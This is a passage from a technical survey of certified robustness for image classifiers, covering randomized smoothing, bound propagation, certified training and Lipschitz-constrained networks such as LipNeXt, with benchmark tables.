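Standard smoothing can issue a false certificate, because an unlucky set of noisy copies may make the base classifier look more consistent than it is. The usual error rate of 0.001 applies to each image separately, so a service that certified a million images a day could issue up to about a thousand false certificates in that time.

Even when a certificate is false, there may be no attack within its radius, because the proof assumes a worst-case classifier and the real one is rarely that bad. Making errors rarer also shrinks the radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet hardly depended on the error rate. For most defenders, the computation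 and the lost accuracy are much bigger drawbacks than the chance of a false certificate.

### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink in high dimensions

Gaussian smoothing can certify against exactly the changes within an ℓ2 ball of some radius R. Like any ℓ2 certificate, it therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d on an image with d values.

Three groups showed in 2020 that changing the kind of noise mostly does not get around this. Kumar and colleagues proved that if every pixel value gets independent noise from the same distribution, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Blum and colleagues showed that any noise distribution strong enough to protect against ℓ∞ changes must add very large noise to most pixels. Greg Yang and colleagues found a similar barrier for every certificate that uses only the probabilities of the labels.

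The reason resembles the arithmetic in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. If an attacker changes each of an image's d values by ε, the changes add up to dε in the attacker's direction, while independent noise with standard deviation σ mostly cancels and adds up to only about σ√d. When dε is much larger than σ√d, the noisy copies of the original image hardly overlap with those of the altered one. A base classifier could then vote one way on the first set and the other way on the second, and the votes on one image cannot rule out such a classifier. To keep the two sets overlapping, σ has to grow roughly in proportion to ε√d.

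For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ε√d is 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224 by 224 colour image. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying the larger image would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of pixel values. The clean accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' classifier had already fallen to 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

Higher resolution partly compensates because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images stay recognisable under more noise. Averaging each block of four by four pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into a 56 by 56 one and cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. If the small image contains everything the classifier needs, the large one can tolerate four times the σ and get four times the ℓ2 radius. Its √d is also four times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The shrinkage that Kumar and colleagues proved applies when the noise level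 is fixed, so extra pixels that repeat the same content need not reduce the ℓ∞ radius, though they don't increase it either.

Later work tries to overcome these limits by using more information. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* collects votes under a second noise distribution, which can rule out some of the worst-case classifiers that fit the first set of votes. According to Sun and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues proposed a two-stage ℓ∞ method in 2024 that divides a fixed amount of noise between the stages but does not extend to ℓ2. A defender who needs a certificate at 8/255 can instead use bound propagation, which works with the ℓ∞ norm directly but has to analyse the network itself.

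## Bound propagation and certified training

Bound propagation starts with the set of all images an attacker may submit and computes, layer by layer, the values the network could produce from them. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the starting set is an interval for each pixel value.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps one lower and one upper bound for every value in the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the calculation. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP stores each input's interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r, and computes

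μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because, in the worst case, each input moves in whichever direction pushes the result furthest. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval:

new lower bound = max(0, μ′ − r′)

new upper bound = max(0, μ′ + r′)

Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The output's midpoint is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and its radius is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the certifier checks whether the correct label's lower bound exceeds every other label's upper bound. (Gowal and colleagues get a tighter result by bounding the difference between two scores directly.) The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

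These bounds are always valid but can be very loose. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and a margin z = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The two neurons are always equal, so z is always 0.1 and the label never changes. IBP tracks only the range of each neuron, 0.4 to 0.6, so it allows for h₁ = 0.4 and h₂ = 0.6 at the same time. This gives a lower bound of −0.1 on z, so IBP cannot certify the label.

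### Tighter relaxations

A linear relaxation avoids this error by expressing each neuron in terms of the network's inputs. In the example, x is always positive, so h₁ and h₂ both equal x. They cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.1.

The relaxation loses accuracy when a neuron is unstable, meaning that its input s could be negative or positive. ReLU's graph then has a bend, and the relaxation replaces it with the smallest triangle that contains it:

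h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

Here l and u are the lower and upper bounds on s. If x in the example ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle allows each neuron to take any value from 0 to 0.5 when x is 0. The lower bound on z is then −0.4, which is tighter than IBP's −0.9, but neither bound proves that z is positive.

Semidefinite relaxations also track products of neurons' values, which rules out some combinations that a separate triangle for each neuron would allow. A ReLU's output h is either 0 or equal to its input s, so h(h − s) = 0. The relaxation treats each product in this equation as a new variable and requires the matrix of all products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that any matrix of genuine products satisfies. The matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the computation soon becomes very slow.

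Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a compromise in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*. Their method keeps at most 32 products per hidden layer and checks each one only against the squares of its two factors. They compared the three relaxations on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

| Relaxation | Certified robust accuracy (%) | Time per image |
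|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31 | not reported |
| Second-order cone | 52.31 | 19 seconds |
| Semidefinite | 86.15 | 5.5 hours |

PGD left 90.00% of the images correctly classified, so the linear relaxation missed most of the network's robustness. The semidefinite relaxation had an advantage because the network had been trained with a semidefinite bound. But it took 5.5 hours per image, so the standard test set of 10,000 digits would take more than six years. For each wrong label, Maleki and colleagues tried faster relaxations first and used the semidefinite one only where those failed. This gave the same certified accuracy and reduced the time to 45 minutes per image, which is still far too slow for a network this small.

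### Branch-and-bound and complete verification

Branch-and-bound gets exact answers by splitting a problem into cases. In the example with x between −1 and 1, a verifier can consider negative and positive x separately. Both neurons output 0 when x is negative, and both output x when x is positive. In each case z is exactly 0.1, so the verifier can easily prove both cases even though it failed to prove them together. For a real network, the verifier splits on one unstable neuron, bounds both cases, discards those it has proved, and splits the rest again. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases.

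No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, because deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. A clause might be "a or b or not c". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that turns such puzzles into networks. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One neuron per clause detects a violation. For the example clause, ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable detect inputs other than 0 and 1.

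The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input triggers none of these detectors. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and every other problem in NP too. Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is also in NP, since anyone can check a proposed example by running the network once. The benchmark's practical purpose is to catch faulty verifiers, which is possible because its designer knows the right answers in advance.

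α,β-CROWN won the July 2026 competition by combining optimised linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Of the 13 tools, vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. The table lists some of the competition's networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
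| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The largest network sizes are a misleading measure of what a defender can certify. The image generators have only five inputs. The 18 problems for VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and their inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool solved the hard ones. The vision transformers are tested against changes to every pixel, but with a budget of only 1/255, and they have fewer than 80,000 parameters and about 60% clean accuracy. Swin-L, the adversarially trained transformer discussed earlier, is more than 2,000 times as large.

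Better evidence comes from six seven-layer convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained for certification and contributed to the competition. Given 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 cases. The unsettled share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

The cone relaxation of Maleki and colleagues certified slightly more images than α,β-CROWN in most of their tests on small networks trained for certification. But on CIFAR-10 it led by at most two images out of 200, and it took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN. They ran α,β-CROWN with a 120-second limit per problem on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, so a defender with better hardware might see no lead.

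How a network was trained can matter more than its size for verification. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on adversarially trained seven-layer networks, and it could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

### Training on an upper bound

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by putting the bound into the loss. For each training image, IBP gives the correct label's lowest possible score and every other label's highest possible score. The developer computes the ordinary loss from these pessimistic scores. The result, L_IBP, is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, just as the loss that an attack finds, L_adv, is a lower bound:

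L_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP

Adversarial training reduces the left-hand side, and certified training reduces the right-hand side. In the earlier example, where PGD found a loss of 0.9 and missed one of 2.4, IBP might put the bound at 5. If training brings that bound down to 1, no permitted change to that image can raise the loss above 1. Gowal and colleagues give a real example of PGD missing a successful attack. With 200 steps and 10 random starts, PGD failed to make a small network misclassify a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

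A network rarely trains well on the full interval bound from the start. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ordinary training, raised ε slowly from zero, and gradually shifted half the weight in the loss to the bound. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this raised the best certified robust accuracy for a single model from 21.8% to 32.0%. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they certified only 6.1% of images at ε = 1/255.

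The loosest bound worked so well partly because the network adapts to it. The formula r′ = |W|r penalises large weights that cancel each other, as in h₁ − h₂, and training can move the network towards weights for which intervals are nearly exact. Tighter relaxations are also harder to minimise. Jovanović and colleagues, in a 2022 study cited by Melis and colleagues, attributed this to discontinuities in the loss. Some linear relaxations, for example, use one of two straight lines as the lower bound for each unstable neuron, and a tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump. The interval bound changes more smoothly.

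The restriction on the weights reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a seven-layer network trained with IBP alone has a clean accuracy of 67.5%, while the adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues used has 88.7%.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most recent methods recover some of this accuracy by using a little of the interval bound and relying on branch-and-bound for the proofs after training. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe a family of expressive losses, which have a setting α that moves gradually from adversarial training at 0 to pure IBP at 1. Two of them are

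MTL-IBP = (1 − α) × L_adv + α × L_IBP

Exp-IBP = L_adv^(1−α) × L_IBP^α

Neither is an upper bound on the worst-case loss unless α is 1, so a low training loss proves nothing by itself.

Exp-IBP, the multiplicative version, works better for deep networks, whose interval bounds can be enormous. At 24/255, De Palma and colleagues measured an average L_IBP of about 2 × 10¹⁶ on an untrained 18-layer network and about 10⁴ on a five-layer one. If L_adv is 1, L_IBP is 10,000 and α is 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 101, nearly all of it from the bound, while the Exp-IBP loss is 1.1.

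AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June 2026, replaces L_adv with lessons from a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. At each step, PGD attacks the student, the network that the developer wants to certify. The loss then compares the student's label probabilities on the attacked image with the teacher's on the clean one:

AD-CERT = (1 − α) × KL(teacher on clean image ‖ student on attacked image) + α × L_IBP

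The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the ideal gap between the student's two scores is log 4, or about 1.39, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger gap. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with the bound.

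The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. CC-DIST also uses a teacher, but matches its internal features instead of its label probabilities.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
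| Kaulen's competition network | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks at both budgets, but Kaulen's network does better on both measures at 2/255. At 8/255, AD-CERT leads the other ReLU networks by about a third of a percentage point. A separate comparison in the same paper lists AD-CERT at 35.60% for that budget, which nearly eliminates the lead. In that comparison, AD-CERT also beats CC-DIST by 5.4 points at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues ran CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings. CC-DIST's developer had reported 64.60% with his own settings.

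Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen slowly for ReLU networks, from 32.0% in 2018 to 35.8% in 2026, although clean accuracy has improved more. SortNet, a different kind of network whose output can change only at a limited rate, reaches 40.39%. The next section covers such networks.

Comparing AD-CERT's students with their teachers shows what a network gives up to become certifiable. The figures are again percentages on CIFAR-10.

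| Budget | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

At 8/255, clean accuracy falls by nearly 20 points and accuracy under attack by about five. In return, the defender knows the student's true robust accuracy at this radius to within a point, while the teacher's could be almost anywhere up to 41.99%.

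### Certified training as an empirical defence

A defender might also use certified training to resist attacks, even without proofs. De Palma and colleagues tested this by comparing it with adversarial training that used 5 or 10 steps of PGD, at ℓ∞ budgets up to 24/255. For each method with an adjustable setting, they chose the value that gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on held-out images, whereas earlier studies had mostly chosen it to maximise certified accuracy.

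De Palma and colleagues also tested whether interval bounds could fix a weakness of training with one-step attacks. This training needs less compute, but it can produce a network that is still easy to fool, with accuracy under PGD falling to nearly zero in the worst cases. N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds random noise before the step, prevents this drop at small perturbation budgets but not always at large ones. The researchers added the bounds through Exp-IBP and through ForwAbs, their own penalty, which needs less compute and approximates the final interval width with one extra pass through the network.

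The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets, for seven-layer networks trained for 160 epochs. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1 (77.1) | 21.1 (58.4) | 15.1 (40.0) | 6.2 (23.6) |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3 (79.8) | 18.2 (64.1) | 11.5 (49.3) | 5.5 (28.5) |
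| N-FGSM | 37.8 (77.3) | 7.1 (62.4) | 0.2 (57.5) | 0.0 (29.1) |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9 (74.3) | 17.6 (46.5) | 14.4 (30.2) | 4.3 (16.9) |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4 (76.3) | 20.7 (31.3) | 14.8 (23.0) | 3.3 (6.9) |
| IBP alone | 29.4 (39.4) | 21.7 (31.7) | 16.7 (23.5) | 3.8 (7.3) |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP alone beat ten-step adversarial training by 1.6 points, without generating any attacks during training. Its lead at 16/255 was within the margin of error. At both budgets, interval bounds also certified nearly every image that survived AutoAttack. But the clean accuracies were very low. At 24/255, IBP's network reached only 23.5%, compared with 10% for always giving the same label.

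At the usual budget of 8/255, ten-step adversarial training still performed best. Exp-IBP was about one point more robust than the five-step version but 3.5 points less accurate on clean images, and the fast interval bounds used to train it could not certify any of its images. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training was clearly better, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes.

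Certified training also did worse on a deeper network. With a shorter 30-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, Exp-IBP and ten-step adversarial training both reached 15.3% on a five-layer network. On an 18-layer network, Exp-IBP reached 13.7% and adversarial training 15.8%. The deeper network's interval bounds start out so large that reducing them uses more of its capacity.

Some earlier studies had reported that certified training could beat adversarial training at 8/255, but their baselines were weak. For example, Mao and colleagues found in 2024 that a certified method reached 36.1% against 35.9% for adversarial training, but N-FGSM alone reaches 37.8% on the same kind of network in the table above.

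Transfer attacks usually do less damage than AutoAttack. This favours the adversarially trained network because its clean accuracy is higher. At 24/255, a transfer attack would have to break more than two-fifths of the images that the ten-step network gets right before the IBP network could overtake it. Djilani and colleagues' transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates broke fewer than 20% at 16/255, although on ImageNet and with a different network.

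## Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Bound propagation has to analyse the network again for every image. A developer can avoid this by building a network whose scores provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate, for any input. A single run then gives both a label and a certificate. SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in the previous section, works this way in the ℓ∞ norm, but most such networks use the ℓ2 norm.

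### From a rate of change to a radius

Let F be the function that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each label. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′

If an attacker moves the image by a distance ε, the list of scores therefore moves by at most Lε. The margin, the top score minus the runner-up, shrinks fastest when the top score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount t. The list then moves by √(t² + t²) = √2 × t, so t is at most Lε/√2, and the margin shrinks by at most 2t = √2 × Lε. The label cannot change until the margin M reaches zero, so the certified radius is

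R = M / (√2 × L)

With a constant of 1, a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.1414. That is just above 36/255, or 0.1412, the standard benchmark radius for these networks. An attacker with this budget can change one pixel value by 36 of its 255 steps, but can change every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by less than a tenth of a step. (In the ℓ∞ norm, both scores can move by the full Lε, so the radius is M/(2L).)

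Randomized smoothing uses the same principle. Brau and colleagues note that applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed classifier's probability for a label gives a score that changes at a rate of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. The margin between two such scores therefore shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing it by that rate gives exactly the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues.

### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

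Computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, but any upper bound on L gives a valid certificate. Szegedy and colleagues proposed the simplest bound in 2013, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1.

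The product is usually far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches most in the direction that the earlier layers stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For 25 such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about 10¹⁵. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product is also too large because it is valid for any activation function with a constant of 1, so it doesn't use the particular shape of ReLU.

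Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found that for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants exceeded the steepest rate of change they measured at real images by about 40 orders of magnitude. On a smaller network, they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest rates with one another to look for steeper points, and the rates less than doubled. The true constant near natural images is therefore probably much closer to the measured rate than to the product, but sampling cannot prove this.

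A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary ResNet-56 whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image is 10.2 but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

### Orthogonal layers and training for margin

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so its spectral norm is 1. The product of the norms over any number of such layers is also 1, and this bound is exact for the matrices. A developer could instead scale an ordinary matrix down until its spectral norm is 1. The bound would still be valid, but directions other than the one the matrix stretches most would shrink at every layer. A direction that loses 10% per layer keeps only 3% of its length after 32 layers, and a margin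 that depends on it shrinks just as much.

Developers make matrices orthogonal in three ways. A penalty in the training loss pulls each matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A formula can compute an exactly orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters, but training has to evaluate the formula at every step. The training algorithm can also start from an orthogonal matrix and move only to other orthogonal matrices.

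A known Lipschitz constant is useful only if the margins are also large. Many developers therefore subtract an offset from the correct label's score during training, so that the network has to learn a larger margin. Doubling every score of a finished network doubles both M and L and leaves the radius unchanged, but the choice of L still matters during training. A network with a small L can separate its scores only by keeping images far from the decision boundary, while one with a large L can produce the same separation over a much shorter distance.

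Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with different constants. The figures are percentages.

| Constant L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved both clean and certified accuracy, so the tightest limit did not give the best certified accuracy. Further increases in L improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy.

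### Why attention resists this treatment

Attention, the central operation of transformers, replaces each token (for images, usually a small patch) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The layer computes the weights from products of tokens, so its output, like x², has no maximum slope. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm.

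A small example shows why. The three tokens are single numbers, 0, 10 and −10, and all the layer's parameters are 1. The first token's product with each of the three is zero, so its output is their unweighted average, 0. If the first token increases slightly, the average gives more weight to 10, and the output increases by about 67 times as much as the token. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, it increases by about 6,700 times as much.

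Replacing the products in attention with squared distances gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but it grows with the number of tokens. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified attention in another way and trained language models with 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The values inside that network reached at most 160 on a large batch of text, so it behaved far better than its bound implied. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

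### How LipNeXt works

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) presents a network that uses neither attention nor convolutions. The network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had fewer than 100 million.

The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights and so leaves the surface. LipNeXt keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface, and multiplies the weights by a small rotation:

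W_new = W × exp(A)

Here A is a small skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. The exponential of such a matrix is a rotation. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of A are −θ and θ, the exponential is a rotation by the angle θ.

The exponential is the infinite sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which takes a lot of computation for a large matrix. Large networks train in small steps, so Hu and colleagues stop after A²/2 for the smallest steps and after at most two more terms for most others. Each of the smallest steps can then stretch a vector by up to about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate, so the algorithm resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

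The network also has to combine information from different parts of the image. A convolution does this by replacing each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours, which usually shrinks some patterns. Averaging adjacent pixels, for example, turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. (Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails when the convolution is as wide as the image: weights of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 on a ring of three pixels preserve distances. It does hold for the small convolutions that networks normally use.)

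LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of the channels by one position in each block, a sixteenth in each of the four directions. Orthogonal matrices then mix the channels at each position. Without shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also reduced it, to 67.4%, possibly because the network lost information about position.

The activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves the size of changes in negative values, which ReLU sets to zero. A β of 0.75 worked best, but was only 0.7 percentage points better than a β of 1.

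### Results on ImageNet

With two billion parameters, LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A separate network of the same size, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. The table compares their accuracies, in percent, with those of two earlier convolutional designs, LiResNet and BRONet.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
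|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues also varied the network's size, using a random 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and certifying at radius 1. The table arranges their results by approximate parameter count to show whether extra parameters help more in wider layers or in additional ones. Width is the number of channels, and each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

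| Parameters | 32 layers, varying width | Width 2,048, varying depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 40.5, 22.9 (width 1,024) | 30.7, 22.4 (8 layers) |
| 128 million | 43.5, 24.5 (width 1,456) | 43.5, 24.7 (16 layers) |
| 256 million | 45.8, 26.2 (width 2,048) | 45.8, 26.2 (32 layers) |
| 512 million | 48.5, 28.2 (width 2,896) | 47.0, 26.9 (64 layers) |
| 1 billion | 51.7, 30.0 (width 4,096) | 47.5, 26.8 (128 layers) |

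Each time the number of parameters was doubled by widening the network, certified accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers helped at first, but going from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement.

The flattening with depth is less certain than it appears in the table. The table's last entry, a network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048, has 47.5% clean and 26.8% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues also compared five shapes of network with a billion parameters each, and in that comparison the same shape reached 50.1% and 28.9%. The two runs may have used different training settings. If the higher figures are right, the last doubling of depth added two points, as much as any doubling of width.

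### What scale has and has not achieved

These results suggest that certification now benefits from larger models, as ordinary accuracy has for years. Earlier designs stopped improving at modest sizes and were slow to train. The billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, while BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with a twelfth of the parameters. LipNeXt's advantage comes mainly from its size, since with both models at about 65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, it certified 71.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 and BRONet certified 70.6%.

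But the remaining gap is large, and larger networks are closing it slowly. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 on the full ImageNet. At that rate, another ten points would take eleven doublings, or about four trillion parameters, though this is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates from a single doubling. At radius 1, the larger network certified fewer than a quarter of the images, while the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% using models pretrained on much more data.

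Adding training data may improve certified accuracy more than enlarging the network. BRONet trained with generated images came within half a point of the largest LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth of its parameters. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters added only two points, whereas adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated images for ImageNet, so nobody knows how much of the gap more data would close there.

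Later work has not surpassed LipNeXt on these tests. LiST, from July 2026, adjusts the Lipschitz constant during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. Its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 63.1%, ten points below LipNeXt's result without generated images, but LiST was designed for reliable confidence and used a smaller network. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues reports no higher ImageNet result.

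### Does certification have to reduce accuracy?

According to Mangal and colleagues, accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict if images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. Earlier research found that standard datasets meet this condition at the usual perturbation budgets. If two images with different labels are closer than 2ε, some conflict is unavoidable because the balls of radius ε around them overlap, so permitted changes to each could produce the same image.

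With two classes, the argument is short. Define a single score as

F(x) = ½ × (distance from x to the nearest dog − distance from x to the nearest cat)

and label x a cat when the score is positive. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At any cat image, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2ε, so the score is at least ε. For a single score with a constant of 1, the certified radius is simply the size of the score, so every cat is correctly classified and certified at radius ε. The same holds for dogs.

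To build this classifier, a developer would need to know every natural image in advance. A developer who has only the training images gets a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels new photographs poorly.

Leino (2023) proved in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce can also be produced by one for which the simple margin check certifies exactly the robust points. But networks built from matrices and functions such as ReLU are piecewise linear, so the edge of their certified region consists of flat pieces. The points at a fixed distance from a corner in the decision boundary form a curve, which flat pieces can only approximate.

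The error can be severe in high dimensions. In Leino's thought experiment, flat boundaries meet at right angles, and the check refuses to certify anything in a cube of side ε beyond the corner. Only the part of the cube within ε of the corner is really unsafe. In two dimensions that is 79% of the cube, but in ten it is only 0.25%, so nearly all the refusals are mistaken. A network can reduce the error by using many more pieces to approximate the curve, which requires parameters beyond those it needs to be robust. Leino suggests curved activation functions instead. (LipNeXt's activation is piecewise linear, although the pooling step near its output is not.)

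If capacity is the main obstacle, larger networks should improve both clean and certified accuracy. LipNeXt's width experiments fit that prediction, though the gains are uneven. On CIFAR-10 with generated images, doubling the network to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, to 92.7%, but raised certified accuracy by only 2.5 points at a radius of 36/255 and 0.9 points at 108/255.

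## Certified and adversarially trained models compared at equal budgets

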